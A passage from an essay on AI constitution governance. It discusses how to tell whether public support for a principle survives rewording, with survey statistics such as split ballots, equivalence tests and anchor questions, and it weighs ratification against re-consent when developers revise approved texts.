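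Endorsements carry over less consistently when a word is replaced with a synonym. Replacing "assist" with "help" is probably safe, but replacing "honest" with "truthful" may not be, because an AI can mislead someone while saying only true things. O'Hara and colleagues found a small average difference between "wrong" and "inappropriate", which suggests that many such swaps would preserve an endorsement. But the results for "welfare" show that a swap can also change people's answers substantially.

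Changing a positive rule to a negative one usually replaces a duty to act with a duty to refrain. For example, a model that stays silent follows the rule "don't lie" but not the rule "tell the truth". Even when two wordings are exact opposites, people can give different answers to them, as the experiments in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* showed for "forbid" and "allow".

People who endorse a rule don't necessarily endorse everything it logically implies. A rule that an AI "must" warn users implies that it "may" warn them, but someone who voted for the duty could reasonably reject a text that makes the warning optional. An endorsement may not carry over to a stronger rule either, since people who like an occasional warning may not want one in every answer.

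Rewording a standard as a maximum removes the point at which the model has done enough. People who want short answers don't want a one-word reply to a question about their mortgage, but the reworded rule favors one. If the training method needs a comparison, the developer can use the template that Huang and colleagues rejected, which quotes the approved statement, and then check how the model applies it.

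Widening a rule extends it to cases that voters never considered. For example, changing a ban on insulting users to a ban on insulting anyone would rule out most political satire. Narrowing a rule can also lose voters' support, even though they approved everything that remains, because they may have approved it only because it applied to everyone. Voters who endorsed a ban on insulting anyone might reject one that protected government ministers but not the opposition.

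Adding an exception can make a principle more popular and still change it. For example, more people might approve of a rule about keeping secrets if it allowed a model to act when a life is at risk. That increase in approval would satisfy the condition on support, so the readers have to say whether the principle has changed. Some exceptions only state what nearly everyone had assumed. Adding one of these can count as a clarification, since no text can spell out every assumption. The same test works for priorities. If a developer ranks honesty above kindness, readers should see cases where the two conflict before they say whether anything has changed.

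Merging principles that mean nearly the same thing is usually harmless, but people who approved kindness and honesty separately haven't said how a model should combine them. The developer could keep the two principles separate or ask people about the combined version.

Splitting a principle can invalidate its endorsement if people accepted one part only because of the other. For example, some people may accept medical facts from an AI only because it also tells users to see a doctor. In Constitutional AI, the feedback model is given one principle at a time, so after the split it could apply the rule about facts to an answer that doesn't mention a doctor. Splitting a list of independent duties is less risky, although it can give the topic more weight in training.

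A translation can change what a principle requires even when it matches the dictionary. German speakers can translate "fair" as "gerecht", which is closer to "just", or use the borrowed word "fair". Bilingual readers can judge whether the requirement has changed, but speakers of the two languages may also understand the same idea differently. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research showing that survey questions often work differently across cultural groups. German support for a principle therefore has to come from people who read it in German. If a developer collects votes in several languages and trains the model on an English text, only those who voted in English have approved the wording used in training.

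## Measuring whether support survives a rewording

Suppose a developer runs a split ballot in which 80 percent of one half approve the old wording of a principle and 72 percent of the other half approve the new one. At most 90 percent of the original supporters (72 out of 80) would still approve, and the share could be as low as 65 percent. A larger sample wouldn't narrow this range.

### What two percentages can show

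Leave sampling error aside, and let x be the percentage of people who would approve both wordings. All of them approve the new wording, so x can't exceed 72. The percentage who approve at least one wording is 80 + 72 − x, because adding the two figures counts people who approve both twice. That percentage can't exceed 100, so x is at least 52:

80 + 72 − 100 ≤ x ≤ 72

Between 65 percent (52/80) and 90 percent (72/80) of the original supporters would also approve the new wording. The table shows how the whole sample divides at each extreme.

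| Would approve | Least overlap | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both wordings | 52% | 72% |
| Only the old wording | 28% | 8% |
| Only the new wording | 20% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 20% |

Two wordings can have equal support from different people. If 80 percent of people approve each wording, between 60 and 80 percent approve both, so 75 to 100 percent of the original supporters also approve the new wording. At the low end, a quarter of the original supporters reject the new wording and every former opponent accepts it. The range is much narrower for very popular principles. If 95 percent approve each wording, at least 90 percent approve both, so at least about 95 percent of the original supporters also approve the new wording.

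The overlap matters only for claims about the original voters. For a claim about the public as a whole, the 72 percent is enough.

### People whose answers don't depend on the wording

An extra assumption can narrow the range. *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) works out what choices reveal when they depend partly on how the options are presented. In its example, 40 percent of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65 percent do when they would have to opt out.

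A customer who opts in has gone against the default. If defaults only pull people toward the default, that customer would also have shared data under the opt-out policy. So 40 percent share either way, 35 percent refuse either way, and the remaining 25 percent follow the default. Of the 75 percent who choose consistently, 53 percent (40/75) prefer to share.

The same reasoning works for the two wordings if the new one only ever moves people toward no. Anyone who approves the new wording would then also approve the old one, and anyone who rejects the old would also reject the new:

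consistent people = 72% + 20% = 92%

approval among consistent people = 72/92 ≈ 78%

This is the "most overlap" column of the table, so 90 percent of the original supporters carry over. Goldin and Reck call the assumption frame monotonicity. It fails when a new word attracts some people and repels others. Changing "fair" to "equitable", for example, might please some voters on the left and annoy some on the right. If 5 percent of people would approve only the new wording, then 67 percent approve both and 15 percent approve neither. Only 82 percent give consistent answers, about 82 percent of those approve, and 84 percent of the original supporters carry over.

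A developer can test the assumption by comparing support under the two wordings within each group of voters. If the new wording raises support in any group by more than chance would explain, the assumption is false. Finding no such group doesn't prove the assumption true, because people within a group can move in opposite directions. Goldin and Reck show that when the assumption fails, the estimate for consistent people is too close to 50 percent, so the 78 percent here becomes a minimum.

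The method also assumes that the wording doesn't change what people are choosing. Someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't showing a framing effect, because the season gives them a reason to choose differently. Likewise, if a rewording changes what a principle requires, there is no single preference to recover, so the developer has to settle what the principle means first.

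Goldin and Reck also assume that a consistent choice reveals what someone prefers. Acquiescence violates this assumption, because a person who agrees with every statement would approve both wordings and count as a consistent supporter.

How to treat the other 8 percent is partly a philosophical question. If their answers depend on the wording because they have no preference, the developer could reasonably report only the 78 percent. But they may have preferences that the wording hides. In data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found that employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to want the pension, so the consistent employees weren't representative. If frame monotonicity holds, support in the whole population is between 72 and 80 percent. If it doesn't, the range is 52 to 100 percent.

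Averaging the two halves of a split ballot isn't neutral either. Suppose a principle needs 70 percent approval, and 74 percent approve one wording and 64 percent the other. The average is 69 percent, so the principle fails, although 71 percent (64/90) of the people who would answer the same way under both wordings approve it. Goldin and Reck make this point about referendums that need a supermajority.

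Response times might help reveal the preferences of people who are swayed by wording. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, build on evidence that people decide faster when they feel more strongly. They assume that two opposite frames sway an indifferent person equally strongly, then use choices and response times to estimate how many people truly prefer each option. On data that also included a neutral frame, their estimate was very close to the result under that frame and outperformed earlier methods. Online surveys can easily record response times, but longer or harder sentences take more time to read, which would distort a comparison between two wordings.

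### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a developer shows each wording to 200 people, and 80 percent approve the old one and 74 percent approve the new one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 2, so the difference is not statistically significant. But the survey was too small to show whether the wordings are equally popular. A developer who wanted to find no significant difference could simply survey fewer people.

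Very large samples create the opposite problem. With 20,000 people per wording, a drop of one percentage point would be statistically significant, even though a drop that small hardly matters for most purposes.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that support is about the same for both wordings. The developer chooses the largest acceptable gap in advance, say five points, and presumes that the true gap is at least that large. The survey data then have to rule out a fall of five points or more and, separately, a rise of five points or more. Both are ruled out if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5 points.

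To find the number of people n who must see each wording, let p be the level of support, d the margin, and z₁ and z₂ two values from the normal distribution:

n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

With a 5 percent risk of passing a wording whose true gap is five points, z₁ is 1.645. With 80 percent power, two equally popular wordings have an 80 percent chance of passing. The other 20 percent divides between results that look too low and results that look too high, and the value that leaves 10 percent on each side is z₂ = 1.282. At 80 percent support:

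n = 2 × 0.80 × 0.20 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,100

The developer therefore needs about 2,200 people in total. The confidence interval then extends 2.8 points on either side of the observed gap, so the wording passes only if that gap is below about 2.2 points.

Small changes in the requirements can greatly change the sample size needed. A three-point margin requires about 3,050 people per wording, while a ten-point margin requires about 270. The calculation assumes that the wordings are equally popular. If the new wording loses two points of support, which a five-point margin is meant to allow, the developer needs about 2,300 people per wording to have the same chance of passing the test.

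If only a fall in support matters, the developer can drop the test for a rise, and about 790 people per wording are enough. The full test is usually worth the extra respondents because a large rise can also indicate a problem. A vaguer principle may gain support because more people can interpret it to fit their own views.

A wording can fail the test without being less popular. If the confidence interval runs from −7 to +1, the survey is inconclusive, and the developer can survey more people or keep the old text. If it runs from −11 to −6, support has fallen by more than the margin.

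### Asking the same people both wordings

The only way to observe the overlap is to ask the same people both questions. Leaving a few weeks between the surveys and placing the principle among many others make it harder for people to remember their first answer. The developer should also randomize which wording comes first, because reading one version may affect how people answer the other.

Some people will change their answers anyway. On hard moral questions, about one in five may do so even when the wording stays the same, as the kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues suggest. So the developer needs a baseline, which takes four random groups:

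| Group | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old wording | Old wording |
| 2 | New wording | New wording |
| 3 | Old wording | New wording |
| 4 | New wording | Old wording |

Suppose that, among people who approved the old wording, 90 percent in group 1 approve it again and 83 percent in group 3 approve the new one. The rewording then accounts for a loss of seven percentage points rather than 17, because 10 percent would have stopped approving even if the wording had stayed the same. With 500 original supporters in each of these groups, the margin of error on the seven points is about four points.

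Group 2 shows whether answers to the new wording are equally repeatable. If only 75 percent of its supporters approve it again, many people may be unsure what it means. Group 4 shows whether the order matters.

This design can also reduce the number of people an equivalence test needs, because it compares each person's answers to both wordings. If a fifth of people answer the two wordings differently, testing for equivalence within five points takes about 690 people who answer both, instead of 2,200 who each answer one. However, the study also needs people for the two baseline groups and to make up for dropouts between surveys, which offsets much of the reduction. People who return for a second survey may also be more attentive than those who don't.

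### Opinion groups and languages

Total approval can stay almost the same while approval in one group falls. Suppose two opinion groups make up 65 and 35 percent of voters, and 80 percent of each approve the old wording. If 84 percent of the larger group and 72 percent of the smaller one approve the new wording, total approval falls only from 80 to 79.8 percent. But approval in the smaller group has fallen by eight points, and a developer who chose principles by group-aware consensus has promised that group some protection.

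The developer should therefore run the equivalence test in each group that had a say in the original selection. With two groups and two wordings, 1,100 people per wording in each group makes 4,400 people in total. If each group has an 80 percent chance of passing when support has not changed, both pass only 64 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent requires about 1,360 people per wording in each group.

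Comparing languages is harder because a developer can't randomly assign which language people understand. A developer can randomly give bilingual people the English or German version, but this tests the translation only for bilingual people.

Researchers in psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, call the missing property measurement invariance, which means that a question works the same way in different groups. In a simple model for answers on a rating scale, the answer of person i in group g is:

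answer = a(g) + b(g) × attitude(i) + random error

If b is the same in both groups, a given difference in attitude changes the average answer by the same amount in each. If a is also the same, people with the same attitude give the same answer on average, and the developer can compare the two groups' averages. If a is lower in German, German speakers will seem less supportive than English speakers with the same attitude.

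Nobody can estimate a and b from one question, because the attitude is unobserved. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, testing invariance requires several questions about the same idea. One method, differential item functioning analysis, compares people in different groups who answered the other questions similarly. Suppose that among people who approved eight of ten other statements about equal treatment, 85 percent of English readers approve "be fair" but only 60 percent of German readers approve "gerecht sein". The translated word is then a more likely explanation than a general difference in values. But if the other ten translations have the same fault, the comparison won't reveal it. Interviewing people about what they take the words to mean is a useful check.

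### Linking surveys from different years

If a developer rewords a principle three years after the vote, opinion may also have changed. The best solution is a new split ballot that includes the old wording, which also shows whether people still support the original text.

When that isn't possible, anchor questions help. These are questions that the developer repeats in the new survey without changing anything:

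wording effect ≈ change in the reworded question − average change in the anchor questions

If support for the reworded principle fell from 80 to 70 percent and support for the anchors fell by an average of six points, the estimated wording effect is −4 points. This assumes that support for the principle would otherwise have changed as much as support for the anchors did, so the anchors should cover similar subjects. For example, support for an anchor about privacy is a poor guide to support for a principle about political neutrality.

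Many survey answers change slowly. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) compares answers to 44 questions that appeared in both the 2025 and 2026 rounds of a survey of Baltimore and its surrounding county. Ranking the questions by their average answers gave almost the same order in both years, with a correlation of 0.98. But that survey is largely about topics such as housing and transport, and opinions about AI may well change faster. The correlation also wouldn't reveal a general decline, since it would be perfect even if support for everything fell by ten points.

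### Interviews and AI review

In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks someone to answer a question and explain what they took it to mean. If one in ten people misread a new wording, 20 interviews have an 88 percent chance of including someone who does. If only 3 percent misread it, the chance drops to 46 percent. Twenty interviews are also far too few to measure support.

Interviews take time and trained staff, so Metheney and Yehle tested whether ChatGPT could catch some problems first in *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement* (2025). They gave it 262 questions from established surveys and asked for up to five features of each that might lead people to interpret it differently. One of the researchers then checked the same questions against a list of common faults. ChatGPT and the researcher agreed on whether a question had a given fault about 80 percent of the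 time. ChatGPT flagged a fault the researcher hadn't in about 15 percent of cases and missed one the researcher had found in about 5 percent.

The share of actual faults that ChatGPT missed must be higher than 5 percent, because that figure is a share of all combinations of question and fault, including the many where no fault was found. ChatGPT also flagged something as vague in 98 percent of its reviews, which doesn't help in deciding which questions to fix. The prompt may have encouraged false alarms by asking for up to five features, since the last ones listed were more often off topic.

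Metheney and Yehle ran the test in late 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models would probably do better. But the test covered single questions, while an editor needs to know whether two texts differ. A better prompt would ask the model to describe an answer that complies with one wording and violates the other, much as Xie and colleagues required a concrete case for each conflict in the Model Spec. A person can then check whether the model is right.

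### Simulated respondents

A more ambitious shortcut is to have a language model answer the survey as if it were many different people. Bafna and colleagues did this for 1,271 people in the 2025 Baltimore survey, giving GPT-4.1 each person's profile and answers to 258 questions. The model then predicted their answers to 22 questions that weren't in the 2025 survey. The researchers registered the predictions before anyone took the 2026 survey, so the model couldn't have memorized the results.

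The simulation was fairly good at predicting which questions would get high or low average answers, with a rank correlation of 0.71. It was much worse at predicting how answers would be distributed. The simulated and real distributions differed significantly on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 75 percent of simulated residents chose "stay in your current home", compared with 30 percent of real ones.

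The typical error in the average answer was 6 percent of the scale, slightly more than a five-point margin. If the model made the same error on both wordings, the errors would cancel out and the gap could still be accurate. Bafna and colleagues didn't test this and left the effects of alternative wordings to future research.

Direct evidence on wording effects is discouraging but old. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested several models on five kinds of change to survey questions that affect people's answers and three, such as adding typos, that don't. The models' answers sometimes shifted in the opposite direction from people's, and they also shifted after changes that don't affect people. Models that matched overall public opinion well were not reliably better at reproducing the effects of wording. So a developer can't show that a simulation predicts the effect of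 a rewording by checking that it reproduces the 80 percent support for the old wording.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) says research on response biases has found both similarities and substantial differences between models and people. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work in which simulations predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026), models repeated an experiment on how accurate people think information is. They reproduced the direction of several effects, but the size varied from model to model. Direction alone is of little use in an equivalence test, which depends on whether a drop is closer to two points or eight.

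Simulations are also unreliable for the comparisons between groups that matter for group-aware consensus. Smith (2026) of Pew Research Center reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. They also tended to show some answers as nearly universal. If 99 percent of simulated people approve both versions of a popular principle, the simulation could easily miss a real five-point drop in support.

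The result can also depend on the prompt. In the tweet-labeling study by Reiter and colleagues, the share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53 percent across combinations of model and task design. The models' stated confidence didn't reliably predict which labels would change under another design. So a developer who gets the same gap in ten runs of one simulation still can't tell whether another reasonable prompt would produce it.

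*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) distinguishes using synthetic respondents to check question wording from using them in place of people to compare conditions. Having simulated people vote on two wordings is the second use, though it may look like the first, and it demands much more of the model. For now, a gap in simulated support between the wordings is a reason to test the rewording on people, but finding no gap doesn't justify skipping that test.

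Developers could use Bafna and colleagues' method to test whether simulations deserve more trust. Before each split ballot, developers would publish the gap in support the simulation predicts. After a few dozen ballots, they would know how often the simulation missed a real loss of support.

### Sending only doubtful changes to the full test

A developer can combine these methods so that most edits never need 2,200 people:

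1. **Avoid the change if possible.** If the training prompt can quote the approved sentence, the developer has no new wording to test with voters.
2. **Sort the remaining changes by type.** A spelling correction needs no survey, and a change of a type that rules out carry-over needs its own approval.
3. **Look for a case that separates the texts.** Outside readers and a language model each try to describe an answer that one wording allows and the other forbids. If they find a realistic one, the developer should treat the text as new.
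4. **Interview about 20 people on the new wording.** If several misread it, the developer should rewrite it before paying for a survey.
5. **Match the survey to the risk.** A principle with 90 percent support and a 70 percent threshold can afford a ten-point margin, so a few hundred people per wording are enough. The full test is for contested principles, those close to the threshold, and those where the readers, the interviews or a simulation raised doubts.

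One survey can test many principles at once. Each of 2,200 people could vote on 20 principles, seeing a randomly chosen wording of each, so fully testing all 20 would need no more people than testing one. The developer should also include a few wording changes chosen at random from those that raised no doubts in screening. If some of them fail, screening is missing real losses of support, and more changes should go to the full test.

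## Asking people again

If a rewording fails the tests for carry-over or changes what a principle requires, people have to approve the new text before the developer can claim public support for it. The developer can ask those who voted on the old text or people who have seen neither version.

Re-consent means asking the same people to agree again after the text they agreed to has changed. Each person has authority over their own agreement, so nobody else can give it for them. Ratification is a group's decision on a finished text. For an AI constitution, a new representative sample would vote on the final wording, and the wording would pass if enough of them approved.

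### The original voters or a new sample

Ratification suits an AI constitution better, mainly because the first vote was not consent in the medical sense. A patient can refuse a trial drug, but people who vote against a principle, or don't vote at all, still get the model trained on it. If 80 percent approve a principle, the developer overrules the other 20 percent and justifies this by citing the support of the public as a whole. The 1,002 people in the 2023 vote mattered because they resembled US adults, so another sample that also resembles US adults has just as good a claim to judge the text.

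A new sample also reflects what people think now, and it doesn't depend on whom the developer can still reach. In OpenAI's follow-up to its 2025 study, 685 of about 1,000 participants returned. If 85 percent of them had approved a new text, support among all the original participants could have been from 58 percent, if none of the missing people approved, to 90 percent, if all did.

The original participants know what they meant. Someone who complained that an answer "talks down to the user" can say whether the rule "be respectful" captures the complaint, while a stranger can only say whether it is a good rule. OpenAI's final proposals needed this kind of check, but OpenAI never showed them to participants.

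Voters in a new sample may also miss what a rewording removes. For example, they may approve a rule that AI should keep what users tell it "secure" without knowing that the old rule said "private". People who voted for the old rule are more likely to notice the change. New voters therefore need to see the old text too.

Developers should seek re-consent when they attribute a text to particular people. The Collective Intelligence Project helped people returning from long prison terms write a constitution, and a random sample of Americans can't approve changes to it on their behalf. A developer that says "our participants endorsed these principles" likewise needs those participants to approve any changes. If the claim is about the public, the developer should hold a new vote and tell the original participants, who can object if it has misread them.

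### A public vote after expert edits

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a process for writing AI policies that ends with a ratification vote. The team ran it three times with Americans. In each run, 250 to 300 people learned about an issue, wrote down their views and voted on each other's answers. GPT-4 turned the points of agreement into draft clauses, and experts revised them. Another 250 to 300 people commented on the revised policy, and the organizers edited it again. Finally, 1,000 people read the finished policy, along with reasons for and against it, and voted.

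| Policy for AI assistants | Overall support | Lowest support in any demographic group | Cost of recruiting participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% | $12,000 |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% | $9,651 |
| Vaccines | 78% | 72% | $9,544 |

Each run took about two weeks, and about 90 percent of the people recruited for each stage finished it. The costs exclude staff time, and the organizers found the experts through personal contacts. Still, a large AI company could easily afford to repeat such a vote.

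Support for individual clauses ranged from 63 to 95 percent, so a popular policy can contain a clause that would fail a 70 percent threshold on its own. A developer who wants to cite public support for a particular rule needs a vote on that rule. Konya and colleagues also acknowledge that a policy often needs tighter language than their process produces before anyone can implement it. If a developer tightens the language after the vote, the public will again have approved a different text from the one in use, so the vote has to come last, after any conversion into a training format.

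In the final stage, the researchers asked people whether they supported the policy both before and after they rated its clauses. Support rose every time, although the text had not changed. Konya and colleagues take this as basic evidence of deliberation. Rating the clauses may well have helped people understand the policy better, but those who had just approved most of the clauses may also have felt it would be inconsistent to reject the whole. The experiment had no comparison group, so it can't separate these explanations.

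### The same people judging a revision

A team led by Google DeepMind studied how people respond to a revised text after criticizing the original. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 UK residents on a system called the Habermas Machine. In small groups, usually of five, each member wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted statements for the group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The members then ranked several statements, criticized the winner and ranked revisions of it. Finally, they chose between the winning original and the winning revision.

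In three sets of groups totaling 1,692 people, participants preferred the revision 68, 64 and 66 percent of the time. They might have done so just because it came later, or because they had worked to improve it. To check, Tessler and colleagues had another 245 people write criticisms and then judge new statements, some from a system given the criticisms and some from one that wasn't. The groups still ranked the statements informed by the criticisms higher. A developer who asks the same people to judge a revised principle needs a similar control to tell whether they like the new words or the feeling of having been consulted.

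Revision also changed whose views the text reflected. By the researchers' measure, minority opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements, which matched the minority's average share of the group, and 36 percent in the revisions. This may be good, since the revisions were more popular, but it means a round of comments isn't neutral.

Opinions also changed when the researchers ran an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. The share who thought the country should try to reduce its number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 percent after deliberation. People who have worked on a text together may therefore no longer resemble the public they came from, which is another reason to have new people take the final vote.

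Later work has mostly questioned the method or tried to make it cheaper. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* is one of two papers from May 2026 that do so.

 

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's 2025 objection that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation. In practice, developers who revise a principle until nearly everyone approves of it may end up with one that requires very little.

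The other paper, *Habermolt* (2026), addresses the burden on participants, who still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. The representatives might find objections with little effort from participants, but a representative's approval is a prediction about a person, not that person's endorsement.

### What medical researchers must do

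Medical researchers often have to decide whether to go back to people who have already agreed to take part in a study. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, explains in *New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Research Subjects* (2020) that US regulations don't define re-consent. The regulations do require researchers, when appropriate, to tell participants about significant new findings that may affect their willingness to continue.

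Researchers can repeat the whole consent process, give participants a short addendum, or tell them about the change orally and keep a record. SACHRP recommends the least burdensome method that fits the circumstances. A newly discovered risk or a longer study may justify asking again, but raising the age limit for new participants from 60 to 70 doesn't require notifying existing ones.

Under firmer international guidelines from CIOMS, a council of medical science organizations, researchers should renew each participant's consent after a substantive change in the study's conditions or procedures. ICH, which sets international standards for drug trials, adds that revised consent documents should clearly identify what is new and an ethics committee should approve them before use.

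Medical researchers' test for asking people again, whether new information could affect their willingness to continue, works well for AI principles. A developer can ask whether a reasonable person who voted yes would want to know about an edit before letting that vote stand. Developers can also easily copy the practices of marking the new words and keeping the request short.

Other medical rules don't transfer so well. The US Food and Drug Administration lets researchers correct spelling, update contact details and translate consent forms without review by an ethics board, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Informed Consent for Clinical Investigations* (2023). Translating a consent form is less risky because each new patient reads and signs the translated version, whereas a developer who translates a principle after a vote is applying old endorsements to words the voters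 never read.

McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Informed Consent* notes that researchers also don't have to pass on new information to people who have finished active participation. Voters finish participating when they close the survey, but the developer keeps citing their votes, so it still has a reason to tell them about changes.

The biggest difference is that a patient can leave a study. When a change affects what participants do, the UK's Health Research Authority requires researchers to inform them and either obtain their consent or safely handle their withdrawal. A voter who withdraws an endorsement is still affected by a widely used model, and one person's refusal couldn't reasonably cancel a rule for everyone else.

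Researchers can sometimes avoid repeated requests by asking for broad consent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that people can agree to later studies when they join the first one. Under US law, broad consent covers only the storage and reuse of identifiable information and biological samples. If a person has refused broad consent, an ethics board can't waive consent for such uses, according to Bloomberg Law's *SACHRP Releases Guidance on Broad Consent Under Revised Common Rule*.

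Developers could ask voters for permission to rephrase principles later without changing what they require. This would answer the complaint that nobody had authorized the edits. Somebody would still have to check that each rewording kept the original meaning, and the permission couldn't reasonably cover substantive changes.

With dynamic consent, by contrast, participants receive updates through a website or app and can change their choices as the research develops. This could work well for a small community with its own constitution. In a large public panel, the people who kept logging in would probably be unusually interested in AI, so their continued approval would be weak evidence of everyone else's.

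### What happens to petition signatures

Ballot initiatives are closer to public votes on AI principles because people sign a text that would apply to everyone. In California, sponsors can amend a proposed measure during a public review before they collect signatures, as long as the amendments are relevant to its original subject. Once they start collecting, sponsors who want different wording have to file a new measure and gather new signatures, which don't have to come from the same people.

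California therefore doesn't use re-consent for petitions. In the Proposition 77 case, the court excused an accident, and a deliberate edit after signing is harder to excuse. California's order of events is worth copying, with public comments and editing before approval of a fixed text.

The comparison has limits, because signatures, unlike most public votes on AI principles, aren't the final decision. A law can also stay unchanged for years, while developers often revise their specifications. If every correction needed a new petition, known mistakes would stay in the text too long.

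### How repeated asking can mislead

Consultation can take a long time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the public consultations that reshaped the US system for allocating donated kidneys. Patients and doctors widely praised the result, but the process took 20 years. A developer that asks about every edit would also tire its participants, and those who stayed would probably be the most patient or the most opinionated.

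Some people change their answers when asked again, for reasons unrelated to the text. If 800 of 1,000 people approve a principle and the developer repeats the question, 80 supporters might say no and 80 former opponents might say yes. Support would still be 80 percent, but only 720 people would have approved both times. If the developer counts every new no as a withdrawal and ignores every new yes, support will seem to fall each time it asks, even if opinion never changes.

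Repeated asking also gives the developer a way to get the answer it wants. Suppose a principle needs 70 percent approval and its true support is 68 percent. In a random sample of 1,000 people, it has about a 9 percent chance of reaching 70 percent by luck. If the developer can keep drawing new samples and stop at the first success, the chance rises to nearly 40 percent after five votes and about 60 percent after ten:

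chance of at least one pass = 1 − (1 − 0.09)ᵏ, where k is the number of votes

Trying different wordings makes this even easier. A four-point wording effect, the median in the General Social Survey experiments, would raise true support from 68 to 72 percent, and the text would probably pass on its first vote. A developer could also remove a popular rule it disliked by repeating the vote until support happened to fall below the threshold.

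Honest organizers can do this without noticing, because they naturally blame an unclear question for a disappointing vote and want to try again, while few people look for faults in the question after a good result. The developer therefore has to decide before seeing any results when it will stop. The Habermas Machine experiments stopped after one round of criticism, and Tessler and colleagues describe further rounds as running to a predetermined stopping point.

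### Three tiers of approval

A developer can limit these costs by matching the procedure to the size and stakes of the change.

| Tier | Changes it covers | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Corrections of spelling and layout | Publishes both versions, tells the original participants and allows 30 days for objections |
| Sample check | Synonyms, translations, merged near-duplicates and proposed clarifications | Has outside readers compare the texts, tests the model and runs a split ballot on a new sample |
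| Full vote | Changes in what a rule requires, permits or gives priority, and texts that fail the sample check | Asks a new representative sample to approve or reject the final text, after showing them the old one and arguments on both sides |

The sample check tests whether both wordings get about the same support. The full vote tests whether the new text has enough support of its own, including in each opinion group that had a say in the original selection.

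A change that would normally go to the sample check should go to a full vote if the stakes are high. Replacing a word with a synonym deserves more scrutiny in a rule about suicide, elections or private data than in a rule about tone. Adding a missing apostrophe can stay in the notice tier whatever the subject, if it doesn't affect the meaning. Substantive changes with low stakes can wait for a yearly ballot, where each person votes on about 20 changes.

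Long specifications are harder to put to a vote. Konya and colleagues say their process suits short, readable guidelines and may struggle with long, technical policies. Few people would read all of Claude's Constitution before voting on one edit. They could vote on just the changed passage, shown alongside the surrounding text and a few example answers, but approving one passage wouldn't mean approving the whole document.

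Someone other than the developer should assign the tier, because the developer has an incentive to call every change a clarification. ICH guidelines for drug trials let ethics committee members vote only if they are independent of the researcher and the sponsor. A small outside panel could assign the tier.

Members of the public should be able to challenge the panel's decision, but one objection shouldn't automatically trigger a vote. Beltoft and colleagues simulated hostile citizens who disputed every provision they reviewed. On average, 2,737 items were waiting for review at the end, and only 40 percent of harmless proposals had entered the constitution. When the hostile citizens proposed harmful rules instead, 444 items were waiting and 67 percent of harmless proposals had entered. Requiring a few hundred people to support each challenge would make it harder to flood the review queue with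 disputes.

Before any full vote, the developer should publish the exact text, the sample size, the pass mark and the order of the questions. It should make at most two attempts, with one revision between them. If both fail, the old text stays for at least a year. If 1,000 people vote and the text requires true support of 70 percent, a single vote needs a pass mark of about 72.4 percent to keep the risk of wrongly passing the text at 5 percent. If the developer plans for two attempts from the start, the pass mark rises only to about 72.8 percent.

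Some changes can't wait for a vote. ICH lets researchers depart from an approved plan to remove an immediate hazard, as long as they report it promptly. A developer who discovers that a principle leads a model to give dangerous medical advice should likewise fix the principle at once, announce the change and hold a vote within a fixed period, such as 90 days.

The developer should also say in advance whether a vote against a rule will be binding. Beltoft and colleagues warn of "participation washing", in which the people in charge invite contributions and then ignore them. They argue that any proposal for public participation should specify how much power participants have. A developer may have legal or safety reasons to keep a rule that voters reject. An advisory vote lets it do so, but it then has to stop describing that rule as publicly approved.

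## Recording versions and what each person approved

Suppose a developer claims in 2029 that the public approved its rule on privacy. To check this, a reader needs the record of the vote, the sentence people voted on, and every edit between that sentence and the current rule. If the developer saved only the latest text and an approval percentage, nobody can check the claim, including the developer's staff. The developer also couldn't run a proper split ballot later, because that requires the exact old wording.

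### What to record

| What to record | Example | Why later readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text and language | "AI should be respectful", in English | People may not support a paraphrase or translation equally |
| Answer options and their order | Agree, disagree, pass | Adding or removing an option can change the result |
| Everything shown with the text | Title, introduction, earlier questions | These can influence the answers too |
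| Date and sample | 1,002 US adults familiar with generative AI, 2023 | It shows whose views the result represents |
| Votes | Number of each answer in each opinion group | A percentage hides small samples and divided groups |
| Every edit | Old text, new text, date, author, reason | Readers can judge whether the edit changed the meaning |
| Source statements | A permanent number for each one | Readers can trace a principle back to the votes |
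| Use in training | The exact prompt and the models trained with it | The training text may differ from the published one |

With permanent numbers, a simple program could have caught the mismatched row on diversity in the table of edits for the 2023 public constitution.

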